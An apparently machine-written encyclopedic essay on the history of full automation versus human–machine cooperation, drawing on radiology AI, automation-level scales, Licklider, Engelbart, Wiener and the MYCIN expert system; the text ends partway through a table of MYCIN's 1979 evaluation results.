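# Human–machine cooperation and full automation as design aims for AI: the historical arguments, trust and accountability

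## Two aims for intelligent machines: replacing a person or working with one

Since the 1950s, designers of intelligent machines have pursued two aims, full automation and human–machine cooperation. In full automation, the machine does the whole task and needs no person in normal operation. In human–machine cooperation, a person and a machine each do part of the task and adjust to each other's work. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued in 1960 for cooperation, which he called "man-computer symbiosis", and people have had the same argument about nearly every kind of program since.

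In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Xu (2026) presents the current case for cooperation, which is that AI should strengthen people rather than replace them. Designers should treat the person and the AI system as a single "joint cognitive system" and try to improve what the two achieve together, while the person keeps final authority. People who accept this still disagree about whether the AI is a teammate or a tool, and critics of the word "teammate" fear that it makes control easier to give up. The case for automation is usually that if the machine does the job well enough, having a person supervise it is an unnecessary expense.

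### One X-ray, read three ways

When a patient has a chest X-ray, a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, looks at it, decides whether anything is wrong and writes a report for the doctor who asked for it. Companies now sell software for every part of that job, and they point to a lack of staff. DeepHealth (2026), owned by the American imaging chain RadNet, cites projections of a radiologist shortage of about 15% in the United States by 2029.

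Oxipit's program ChestLink reports on some patients' X-rays without a radiologist. According to The Verge's *First autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*, from 2022, it sends out a finished report on every film that it rates as entirely healthy and passes the rest to a radiologist. Full automation is limited to the films rated healthy, but it is still a serious step, because if the program rates a sick patient's film as healthy, no radiologist will look at it. Oxipit said that its pilots had produced no "clinically relevant" errors, though this is the company's account of its own product. It also advised hospitals to run the program under supervision for a while before letting it work alone. Two American radiology societies had written in 2020 that autonomous AI was not ready for the clinic, partly because programs often did worse on patients outside the places where developers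 had built them.

DeepHealth's Reporting Pro fills in findings and measurements and drafts the "impression", the report's short conclusion, and a radiologist then corrects and finalises the draft. Aidoc (2026) is preparing a similar product for chest X-rays. The US Food and Drug Administration has given it a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to get a device to patients sooner but does not permit its sale. Aidoc itself lists automation bias among the known risks of such software, meaning people's tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives none, despite evidence to the contrary.

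Which of these two arrangements applies to a program can depend on the jurisdiction. A British company, behold.ai, also had clearance for a program that diagnoses healthy chest X-rays, but in 2022 UK regulators still required a radiologist to review all its decisions. A program with much the same function was fully automated in another jurisdiction.

AZtrauma, which RADIN Health (2026) builds into its radiology platform, assists radiologists. It marks likely fractures, dislocations and joint fluid before the radiologist opens the image, and the radiologist can see those marks while reading it.

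Whether AZtrauma augments anyone is a separate question. Augmentation means that a machine makes a person better at a task than that person is alone, which has to be measured. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a radiologist alone finds 80 of 100 fractures, the program alone finds 90, and the two together find 85, all with equally few false alarms. This is augmentation because the radiologist has improved, even though the program alone would have found more fractures. Synergy means that a pair does better than the better of its two members does alone. Xu holds that well-designed systems can achieve it, and experimenters have tested this claim with radiologists, among others.

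A radiologist is responsible for the final report in both DeepHealth's design and RADIN's, but her work before that point differs. When she starts from a draft, she has to find any mistakes in a text that already looks finished. If she signs drafts without checking them, the reporting is fully automated in practice, even though it carries her signature.

### Ten levels for one decision

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes a traditional approach to automation in which designers gave each task either to the human or to the machine. Intermediate levels of automation came later, as a way to keep the operator involved enough to know what is going on.

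The best-known scale of such levels comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). A teleoperator is a machine that a person controls from a distance, in this case an undersea vehicle with cameras and mechanical arms. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank did not think anyone could yet build a robot to do such work unaided, but they wanted some of the benefits anyway, so they proposed automating by degrees. They also proposed supervisory control, in which the machine acts and a person monitors it and steps in when needed.

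The ten levels below follow the shortened form that most later authors use. Each is applied to the decision of whether to report a chest X-ray as healthy.

| Level | The computer's part | The X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The radiologist reads and reports alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | A menu shows every standard report |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The menu shows three likely reports |
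| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows "healthy" as a proposal |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The report goes out when the radiologist signs |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time | The report goes out in an hour unless the radiologist stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The report goes out and the radiologist gets a copy |
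| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The radiologist can look the report up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own program calls for it | The radiologist gets copies of the reports that the software selects |
| 10 | Acts without reference to the person | The report goes out and no radiologist hears of it |

Reporting Pro is at about level 5. ChestLink is at level 7 or higher for healthy films, depending on what the hospital lets its radiologists see. At level 6, the machine acts unless the radiologist objects, and a radiologist with forty other films to read will often not object.

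Sheridan and Verplank's title for the table limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", a restriction that most people who cite it leave out. Later researchers applied the scale to whole systems and teams, and Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels form a ranking. Even at the seemingly modest level 3, if the software shows three diagnoses and the radiologist never thinks of a fourth, the software's list has largely determined the diagnosis. They also distinguish two meanings of autonomy: self-sufficiency, the ability to do the work without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A machine that can do every step of a job but starts only on a person's order is fully self-sufficient but not self-directed, and a single number cannot represent both properties.

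Autonomy also depends on the size of the task. Johnson and colleagues point out that virtually any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is small enough. The robot cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest run by a US military research agency, had to find their way round a set course with no driver, but they might have been useless for fetching groceries. ChestLink is fully autonomous at reporting healthy chest X-rays but only partly so at reporting chest X-rays in general. Johnson and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a relationship between a machine and a task in a given situation, not a property of the machine.

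The scale also leaves out timing. A person and a machine can share a task by working on it at the same time, or trade it by handing it from one to the other. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate that choice for cars in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*. A driver shares control when the car nudges the steering wheel while she holds it, and trades control when she lets go and the car steers.

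### Four functions, each with its own setting

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later expanded the single scale into four in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each of them to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

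In X-ray reading, acquiring information includes getting the right film to a radiologist soon enough. SimonMed (2026), an American chain of imaging centres, uses AI to move suspected fractures to the front of the queue, and radiologists still read the films. The company says the average wait for a report on a fracture fell by 83.8% between 2022 and 2025, from about two days to under eight hours, and that the wait for films without a fracture also got shorter. Reordering a queue cannot shorten both waits on its own, since moving one patient forward moves another back. Something else must also have sped up over those years, so the sorting probably explains only part of the shorter wait for fracture reports.

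AZtrauma automates part of the analysis by looking for fractures and marking them. The radiologist then chooses how to interpret the mark and what the patient's doctor should do about it. A drafted impression automates much of that choice, but she still makes the final decision. The action is sending the report. ChestLink has two profiles under this scheme. Automation is high at all four stages for a healthy film, but for a suspicious one the program analyses the image only far enough to flag it, and a person chooses what to do and acts.

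The functions overlap. SimonMed's software must analyse an image before it can move a suspected fracture up the queue, so "acquiring information" describes what the radiologist gets from the software rather than what the computer does.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant the four functions as a guide to design. They argued that automation changes a person's work rather than simply removing some of it. A designer should therefore ask first how a given level of automation affects the operator's workload, grasp of the situation, vigilance and skills, and then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of an error. For instance, if a hospital automates the reading of healthy films, its radiologists spend all day on doubtful ones, which is a different job from the one they trained for.

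The model's four functions are useful for describing what a designer has automated, but much less useful for predicting how well the automation will work. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with Kaber, another researcher in the field, that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so their predictions may not match what happens in real operations. Johnson and colleagues add that dividing the task into four functions still leaves out how the person and the machine depend on each other while they work.

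### Risk, trust, reliance, accountability and liability

Risk is the chance that one of these programs misses, say, a small tumour, together with the harm the miss would do.

Trust is the radiologist's expectation that the program would have caught the tumour. Her trust is calibrated when it matches the program's reliability in the case at hand, which can vary from clinic to clinic. SimonMed reports that a model for writing chest X-ray reports found 62.6% of lung nodules before further training on data from the company's own patients. After that training it found 80.8%, but it also raised somewhat more false alarms. A radiologist who had learned to trust the retrained model would be wrong to trust the original as much.

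Reliance means acting on a program's output. When the queue of work is long, a person can rely on a program that she does not trust. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as relying on automation too much and disuse as neglecting automation that would have helped. They blamed designers and managers as well as operators for these failures. They used the term "abuse" for automating a function without considering the people who must work with it, which can lead to both misuse and disuse.

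Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. With Reporting Pro, the radiologist who approves the report can at least be identified. When ChestLink reports an X-ray on its own, someone has to decide beforehand whether the hospital or the manufacturer will explain the result.

Legal liability is narrower. It covers what a court or statute can make someone pay or suffer for the harm. A hospital can be liable for an error that nobody there can explain, while a doctor who explains an error fully and honestly may owe nothing.

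### A third position

Defenders of automation and defenders of cooperation mostly agree that a machine's competence lies in the program, where a tester can measure it and a designer can put it to work, alone or beside a person. On the sociological view of intelligence, competence also depends on taking part in a society's practices, so it is not only a property of one brain or program. Radiologists, for example, work out with one another and with the doctors who read their reports how a healthy chest should look in a heavy smoker of eighty, or how much doubt a report should express, and they keep revising their answers. A program trained on old reports can match past practice closely and still have no part in the next revision. Johnson and colleagues come close to this view when they call autonomy a relationship, but they are making a point about engineering, and the sociological claim goes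 much further. An obvious objection is that a patient with a correct report has no reason to care where the competence lies. A defender of the sociological view would ask who judged the report correct, and by whose standards.

The history of these positions bears on three practical questions. The first is which design performs better, and whether "better" means better than the person alone or better than the machine alone as well. The second is which design earns the trust its record warrants from people who mostly cannot inspect the program. The third is which design leaves someone accountable for an error, such as reporting a sick patient as healthy.

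## 1948–1968: Automation, symbiosis and augmentation

In *Cybernetics* (1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener predicted that automatic machines would devalue the human brain, at least for simple and routine decisions, much as steam engines had devalued the human arm. Over the next twenty years, engineers and psychologists developed most of the positions people still hold on what work should be left to humans.

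### "Any work that a man can do"

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave artificial intelligence its name but contains almost nothing about the people who would use it. McCarthy and colleagues proposed that ten men study the subject for two months in 1956. They started from the conjecture that researchers could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought that computers might be too slow and short of memory, but that the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". Their seven topics included language, abstraction and self-improvement, but not how a person and a machine might work on a problem together. They also didn't discuss whether such machines should replace anyone.

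Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who had helped to write some of the first reasoning programs, predicted that "machines will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man ..." The prediction appeared in *The New Science of Management Decision* (Simon, 1960), so his twenty years ended in 1980. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, also dates it to 1960. Many writers date it to 1965, when Simon reprinted the book's text in a larger one, as RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) does.

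As Muehlhauser points out, the sentence is less sweeping in context. Simon was describing what machines would be technically capable of, and he expected people to keep working because of comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do the work at which it is relatively best, even if one party is better at everything. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes Simon's example from another essay of 1960. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, the share of bookkeepers among employees will fall and the share of stenographers will rise. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involved rough physical surroundings, some unstructured problems, and face-to-face dealings with other people.

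Simon's machines do some tasks and his people do others, so this is not human–machine cooperation. His argument also depends on machine time being scarce. If a firm can buy another computer for less than a stenographer's wages, it has no reason to keep the stenographer, however well she compares with the bookkeeper. The economist Robert Heilbroner thought that automation would eventually cause serious unemployment or a glut of goods. Simon replied in a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books that unemployment was below 4% and falling after half a century of rapid technological progress. That was a fair answer about the previous fifty years, when no machine could do every kind of work that a person could.

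Simon's forecast failed. He also wrote in 1960 that he would be surprised if nobody duplicated the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade, but nobody did. He was more accurate about which abilities would be harder to automate. He thought that engineers were much further from replacing "the eyes, the hands, and the legs", and Langlois found that machines still fell far short of human perception and movement more than forty years later.

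Not everyone in the field shared his optimism. Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that he expected computers to take over a large fraction of low-level decisions. He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came at all.

### Comparing people with machines

To help decide what to automate, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people and the machines of the day each did better. The list appeared in a 1951 report on air traffic control that Fitts edited for the US National Research Council, and engineers still call it the Fitts list.

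| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
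| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who follows the list gives each function to whichever side is better at it. In air traffic control, for example, the machine would calculate when two aircraft will cross, and the controller would decide which should turn.

Fitts's list goes out of date as machines improve. Computers long ago overtook people at storing large amounts of information. Even in 1960, Licklider disagreed with the last entry on the machines' side, because he saw computers as doing only one or a few elementary operations at a time, while the human nervous system had many channels active at once. Fitts and his colleagues had limited their comparison to "present-day machines", but a designer who applies the rule strictly has to take a function away from the person whenever the machine becomes better at it. If the machine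 becomes better at everything, the person has nothing left to do, whereas Simon's rule would still give her the work where the machine's advantage was smallest.

Nehemiah Jordan, another psychologist, objected to the comparison in 1963. He argued that if a designer describes people and machines in the same exact terms, the machine will nearly always seem better, because engineers can build a machine for any function they can describe that way. He thought designers should treat the two as complementary and ask how each could support the other. Lisanne Bainbridge later added that the list doesn't help designers maintain operators' skills. Fitts's own report warned against assuming that people could monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down, but designers remembered the list better than this warning.

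### Licklider's symbiosis

Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) begins with a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can survive without the other. Licklider wanted people and computers to form a partnership that close, and he said that none existed yet.

Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two older arrangements. In one, the machine merely extends a person's arm or eye, and the person supplies all the initiative. In the other, engineers had tried to build a fully automatic system, failed, and kept people on for the functions they could not automate. Licklider called such systems "semi-automatic", and wrote that the people in them were there "more to help than to be helped". His readers would have recognised the adjective, since the US Air Force had named its air-defence network SAGE, for Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. A semi-automatic system and a symbiotic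 one could have the same number of people at the same screens, but the designer of a symbiotic system had given them work that suited them rather than only what was left over.

Licklider's evidence came from a small study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to keep track of what he did during the hours he regarded as work. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious as soon as he had finished them. When he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he found that each experimenter had measured the noise differently. Converting the figures took him several hours, after which he saw the answer in a few seconds. He also realised that he often chose what to work on by whether the clerical work was manageable.

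If a computer could instantly do the work that took up 85% of Licklider's thinking time, he would need only 15% of the time for the same thinking, which would make him about 6.7 times as fast. That is the largest gain consistent with his figures, and it assumes that plotting the data contributed nothing to the insight that followed. A scientist who plots her own data may notice an odd point that she would have missed in a finished graph. Licklider was also the only subject and kept the records himself, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. The study is a good reason to build the tools, but it is not a reliable measure of how much they would help.

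Licklider then divided up the work. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and retrieve information. It would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but with "a clearly secondary status". This division resembles the Fitts list, except that Licklider expected many of the contributions to blend. For example, a person and a computer might each find a relevant precedent, and the computer might then suggest the course of action the person already had in mind.

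People would also handle very improbable situations. Licklider pointed out that the probabilities of many such situations can add up to far too much to ignore. Suppose a thousand things could go wrong independently, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance on any given day. The chance that at least one happens that day is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or nearly 10%. No programmer can write a routine for every such case, so someone has to be able to improvise. Licklider assumed that the person would know when to step in, because computers of the time stopped when they met an alternative the programmer had not foreseen.

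Licklider wanted people and computers to work together at the speed of conversation. A commander of the 1950s who needed a calculation would formulate the problem one day and see a programmer the next. A week later the computer would run for less than six minutes and print twenty feet of numbers, but the commander would already have lost the battle. Licklider asked for computers that many users could share, screens on which a person and a machine could both draw, and programming languages in which a person could state a goal without listing every step.

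Licklider wrote that symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and that machines might in time outdo the brain at most of what it does. He was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", partly to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would do little military problem-solving of any significance before 1980. Licklider calculated that this left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

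Licklider's case for cooperation is therefore limited to a period of history. He thought that people should set the goals because they were better at it for the time being, and he gave no reason for them to continue once machines were better. Someone who wants a person to keep final authority whatever the machine can do, as Xu does, needs a different argument, such as one about accountability, and Licklider doesn't supply one. He also made a fairly modest prediction, that the partnership would think much more effectively "than man alone", which is augmentation. He did not predict that it would do better than the machine alone, and by his own account it eventually might not.

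Licklider's range of 10 to 500 years for the interim is very hard to refute. Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, credits him with expecting a long one. For more than sixty years computers did the busy work while people did the thinking, and in Karpathy's view computers had begun to make some progress on thinking in general only about a year before he wrote. Licklider's engineering forecasts were less accurate. He reported that practically useful speech recognition might be five years away, but Karpathy puts the true figure at 62 years.

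### Engelbart's trained person

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to make people better at solving complicated problems. In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he argued that people always rely on language, tools, methods and training in all three to solve such problems. He treated the person and these aids as one system, and he wanted engineers to redesign all of it together.

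Tools, methods and training affect one another. Engelbart imagined a writing machine that made it easy to rearrange a draft. Besides typing faster, a writer who had one could put down ideas in any order and sort them later. This is a different method of writing, and she would need practice to get good at it. Somebody who tested the machine on its first day, on people who still wrote in the old way, would miss most of the benefit.

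To show how much depends on the tool, he tied a pencil to a brick and had people write with it. They wrote slowly and badly. He asked his readers to consider what people would have written, and what sort of culture they would have had, if every pencil had been that heavy. The demonstration is memorable, but it shows only that people do worse with a worse tool. He would have had to measure separately whether a better tool improves their work, and by how much.

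Engelbart's aim has no obvious end point. In Licklider's account the computer may outgrow its human partner, whereas Engelbart treats a better computer as one more improvement to the person's equipment. This may only postpone the difficulty, though. If the computer could solve the problem unaided, the system of person, tools and training would still be more capable than the person used to be, but the person would no longer contribute to it.

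Work on the two aims often had the same funder. Licklider joined ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, in 1962 and funded both Engelbart's laboratory and research on artificial intelligence. In December 1968 Engelbart showed an audience in San Francisco what his group had built. He used a mouse, followed links between documents, and edited text on a shared screen with a colleague some thirty miles away. The presenters had practised with the system for years, so the demonstration showed what people could do with training but gave no indication of how an office clerk would manage.

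### Wiener, Samuel and the speed of machines

Licklider and Engelbart both assumed that the person could follow what the machine was doing. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, doubted this. One of his examples was a checkers (draughts) program. It gave a numerical weight to factors such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move, and chose the move with the best total. It then went back over past games and adjusted the weights to fit those it had won. Wiener wrote that after ten to twenty hours of this, such a program could beat the man who had programmed it, using tactics he had not foreseen, and had therefore escaped from his "completely effective control".

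Wiener's other argument was that machines can act too fast for people to correct them, even if the machines don't learn. People might eventually be able to understand any machine, but that doesn't help if it has already finished its task. By the time a driver sees the danger and brakes, the car may already have hit the wall. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximize output, whose owner could go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

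Wiener concluded that since people may be unable to intervene, they had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they give a machine is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". His most serious example was a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because humanity would not survive enough real nuclear wars to train it. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country.

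Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known checkers program of this kind, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are those of its programmer, or follow from them by rules the programmer set. Apart from occasional malfunctions, he wrote, a machine's output comes only from what people put into it.

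Samuel was right that his program had no wishes of its own, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on its having any. Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner by running exactly as he instructed. Samuel had specified how his program should adjust its weights, but he could not have listed the weights or the winning moves in advance. If he could have, the program would not have beaten him. Their underlying disagreement is about what counts as control. Samuel meant that every step follows from a human instruction, while Wiener meant that a human can foresee what will happen and stop it. A programmer can have Samuel's kind of control without Wiener's, which is the kind a supervisor needs.

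Licklider discusses the same gap in speed, but mainly as a matter of cost. He argued that a computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so many people should share it. Sharing makes good use of the computer's time, but it doesn't give each person more time to think. Licklider warned that a military commander could not count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision.

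Samuel still disagreed with Wiener in 1981. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, his comments on an earlier, calmer paper by Wiener, he referred to Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation". He granted that computers had by then taken over many tasks that people had once thought of as their own, and supposed that this would have worried Wiener even more.

### The moon over Greenland

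On 5 October 1960, five months after Wiener's article, the displays at the headquarters of the North American Air Defense Command in Colorado showed a large missile attack coming from the Soviet Union. According to many later accounts, the system rated this as 99.9% certain. The warning came from a radar at Thule in Greenland that had been in service for only about a week. Air Marshal Roy Slemon, the Canadian deputy commander, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, which made a Soviet attack on North America seem very unlikely. The officers held off, and the radar turned out to have picked up the moon.

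A radar echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return. The radar's designers had expected echoes from missiles a few thousand kilometres away, and the computer treated the late echoes as if they came from objects at that distance.

Licklider wanted people to handle very improbable situations like this one, but he expected the computer to halt when it met something its programmer had not foreseen. The warning system instead carried on and gave a wrong answer with high confidence, so the officers had to recognise for themselves that the situation needed their judgement. They were able to do so because they knew something that the computer had no data on.

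The case is good evidence that an automatic warning can be badly wrong even when it is issued with high confidence, and that a person with outside knowledge can sometimes catch the mistake. It is much weaker evidence that a person should always make the decision. One success does not show how often officers would believe a false alarm or dismiss a real one. The sample is also biased, because if officers had believed a false alarm and launched, few historians might have survived to record it. The incident did not test full automation against cooperation, because the computer was only meant to warn the officers, who would decide whether to launch.

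Slemon also needed the few minutes he had to ask his question. With less time, he would have been in the position of Wiener's driver. He was also lucky that Khrushchev was away from Moscow. A system that required confirmation from a different kind of sensor might also have rejected the moon as a threat, even if Khrushchev had been in Moscow.

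## 1965–1985: Expert systems and the problem of trusting their advice

In 1965 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and their colleagues at Stanford began building DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of a molecule from the masses of its fragments. It was one of the first expert systems, programs that draw conclusions in a narrow field using rules taken from human experts. Over the next twenty years researchers built others to advise doctors, oil companies and computer makers. Some gave very good advice, but their builders still had to persuade people to follow it.

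### From general search to specific knowledge

Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had tried to separate problem solving from any particular subject. Their General Problem Solver, from the late 1950s, compared the present situation with the goal and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. The same procedure could prove theorems in logic and solve puzzles. Larger problems, though, have far too many possibilities for a general search to go through. For instance, twenty carbon atoms and forty-two hydrogen atoms can join up in 366,319 ways, and adding oxygen or nitrogen allows even more.

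Lederberg had devised a procedure for listing every structure that fits a given formula, without repeats. DENDRAL combined it with chemists' knowledge of where molecules tend to break. The program used that knowledge to exclude most structures in advance, generated the rest, and compared the fragments each one should produce with the actual measurements. Smith (2016), who did his doctoral research in the Stanford group, recalls that by 1989 researchers had learned from such work that specific knowledge of chemistry or medicine does more for performance than a general problem-solving method.

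Funding also favoured narrow programs. In 1969 the US Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from paying for research with no clear relation to a specific military function. Congress softened the wording a year later, but ARPA, which had paid for much of the open-ended work on AI, increasingly wanted projects with a mission. DENDRAL was already four years old in 1969, so the amendment can't have started the shift to narrow programs. MYCIN, the best-known medical expert system, got its first three years of funding from the National Institutes of Health. By the early 1980s companies were paying too. Schlumberger, which surveys oil wells, built the Dipmeter Advisor around the knowledge of one celebrated oil finder, Al Gilreath.

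In an interview for the 1997 book *HAL's Legacy*, Marvin Minsky, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, complained that AI research had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains" while only a small community worked on general intelligence. Feigenbaum had already defended the "knowledge engineers", who turned experts' knowledge into rules, by arguing in 1977 that a program's power comes much more from its knowledge of its subject than from its method of inference.

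The Stanford group had good evidence for this. They took the medical rules out of MYCIN, called what remained EMYCIN, and gave it rules about lung tests or structural engineering instead. The same simple method of inference worked in those fields too, so the differences in what these programs could do came from the rules. This doesn't answer Minsky, who was not asking how to get the best performance in one field. The group conceded in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of their 1984 book on MYCIN, that EMYCIN suited diagnosis from a fixed list of possible causes but not planning or construction.

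### How MYCIN reached its advice

Edward Shortliffe, a medical and doctoral student, developed MYCIN in the early 1970s with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and several physicians. It advised doctors on which drugs to give for blood infections and, later, meningitis. A patient with a severe infection may need treatment before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the doctor must choose drugs that cover the most likely and most dangerous ones. MYCIN had a list of 120 organisms and eventually about 450 rules.

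*Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session about a real patient, a man of 34, although his doctors did not use MYCIN to choose his treatment. One of the rules in it, number 578, amounts to this in plain English:

- If the infection is meningitis,
- and no organisms showed up in the stained sample of spinal fluid,
- and the infection is bacterial,
- and the patient has serious burns,
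- then there is suggestive evidence (0.5) that *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is one of the causes.

MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, which means working back from a goal to the facts. Its goal was to choose a treatment. This required a list of organisms to treat, so the program looked up the rules that had organisms in their conclusions, including rule 578. Rule 578 depended on whether the infection was bacterial, so the program then looked up the rules for determining that. When no rule could settle a condition, such as whether the patient had burns, the program prompted the doctor for the answer.

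The doctor could type WHY instead of answering a question. At the question about burns, the program displayed rule 578 and the conditions it had already established. A second WHY produced the rule one step closer to the goal, the rule for choosing a treatment. The HOW command worked in the opposite direction, from a conclusion back to the rules used to reach it. When the user asked how the program had concluded that the infection was bacterial, it listed seven rules and the strength of the evidence from each. After 43 numbered questions, the program recommended the antibiotics ampicillin and gentamicin. When the user ruled out ampicillin, it offered gentamicin with penicillin.

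These explanations were only as clear as the rules. One rule advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. William Clancey, a student on the project, pointed out that the rule left out the reason, which is that the drug can permanently stain growing teeth. A doctor who knows this can decide that stained teeth are better than an infection that nothing else will cure, but she could not have learned it by typing WHY. The group had also expected MYCIN's rules to be good enough for teaching medical students, but they were not, because the experts had left out so many steps between the evidence and the conclusion.

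### Certainty factors

MYCIN's physicians often said that a finding "suggests" a cause or "lends credence to" it. To represent these judgments, the team gave each rule a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). For evidence in favour, the number was meant to measure roughly what share of the remaining doubt the evidence removed. If a test raised a doctor's estimate of the probability of a cause from 20% to 76%, it removed 56 of the 80 points of doubt, which gives a certainty factor of 0.7.

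When two rules supported the same conclusion, the program combined their factors like this:

CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1)

If the first rule has a factor of 0.7 and the second 0.4, the result is 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. The second rule removes 40% of the doubt that the first one left. The order makes no difference, since 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 is also 0.82.

The formula treats the two pieces of evidence as independent. If both rules depend on the same fact, the program counts it twice. Weak evidence also adds up quickly. For example, ten rules at 0.1 each come to about 0.65. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the book, describes a worse problem in the original method for handling evidence against a conclusion. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring a cause up to 0.999, but a single opposing rule at 0.8 would then pull it down to 0.199. The program ignored anything at or below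 0.2, so it dropped the cause. After the team changed the formula, the same evidence gave about 0.99.

The team disagreed about the numbers as well. In a series of emails in 1976, Jan Aikins passed on a Stanford infectious disease professor's warning that even if the experts at Stanford agreed on the right factors, those on the East Coast probably wouldn't. She worried that defining the factors rigorously would only lead to more disagreement.

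The exact values did not matter much. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding the factors in the rules to coarser and coarser scales. When they allowed only multiples of 0.2, MYCIN recommended the same treatment in all ten cases. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three. One drug often covers several organisms, so the program could recommend the right drug even when it was somewhat wrong about the cause.

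This makes the factors good enough for choosing drugs, but a poor guide to how far a doctor should trust a conclusion. *Pseudomonas*, for example, often kills burned patients and resists most common antibiotics, so the physicians gave it extra weight to make sure doctors treated for it. The 0.5 in rule 578 therefore reflects both how likely the organism is and how bad it would be to miss it. The group later admitted that their attempt to justify certainty factors by probability theory was flawed. A factor of 0.82 did not mean that a conclusion would prove right 82 times in 100, and a doctor who read it that way would have misjudged how far to trust it. Other designers adopted the method anyway, and according to the encyclopedia entry *The Certainty-Factor Model*, it became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems.

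### The blinded test of 1979

In the first two evaluations of MYCIN, experts approved of about 75% of its advice. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains why the team found this hard to interpret. The experts knew they were judging a computer, and there were signs that they held it to a stricter standard than they would a colleague. Nobody knew how a human specialist would have scored, either.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, designed a third test to deal with both problems. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one bacterial, one viral, one fungal and one tuberculous case. Five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor still in training) and a medical student each read a summary of every case and prescribed treatment.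 They could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. MYCIN got the same summaries. The doctors who had originally treated the patients counted together as a ninth human prescriber.

Eight experts from outside Stanford then judged all 100 prescriptions, which Yu and colleagues had put in random order and a standard format. The judges didn't know that one of the prescribers was a computer. They marked a prescription acceptable if it was equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

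| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (out of 10) | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
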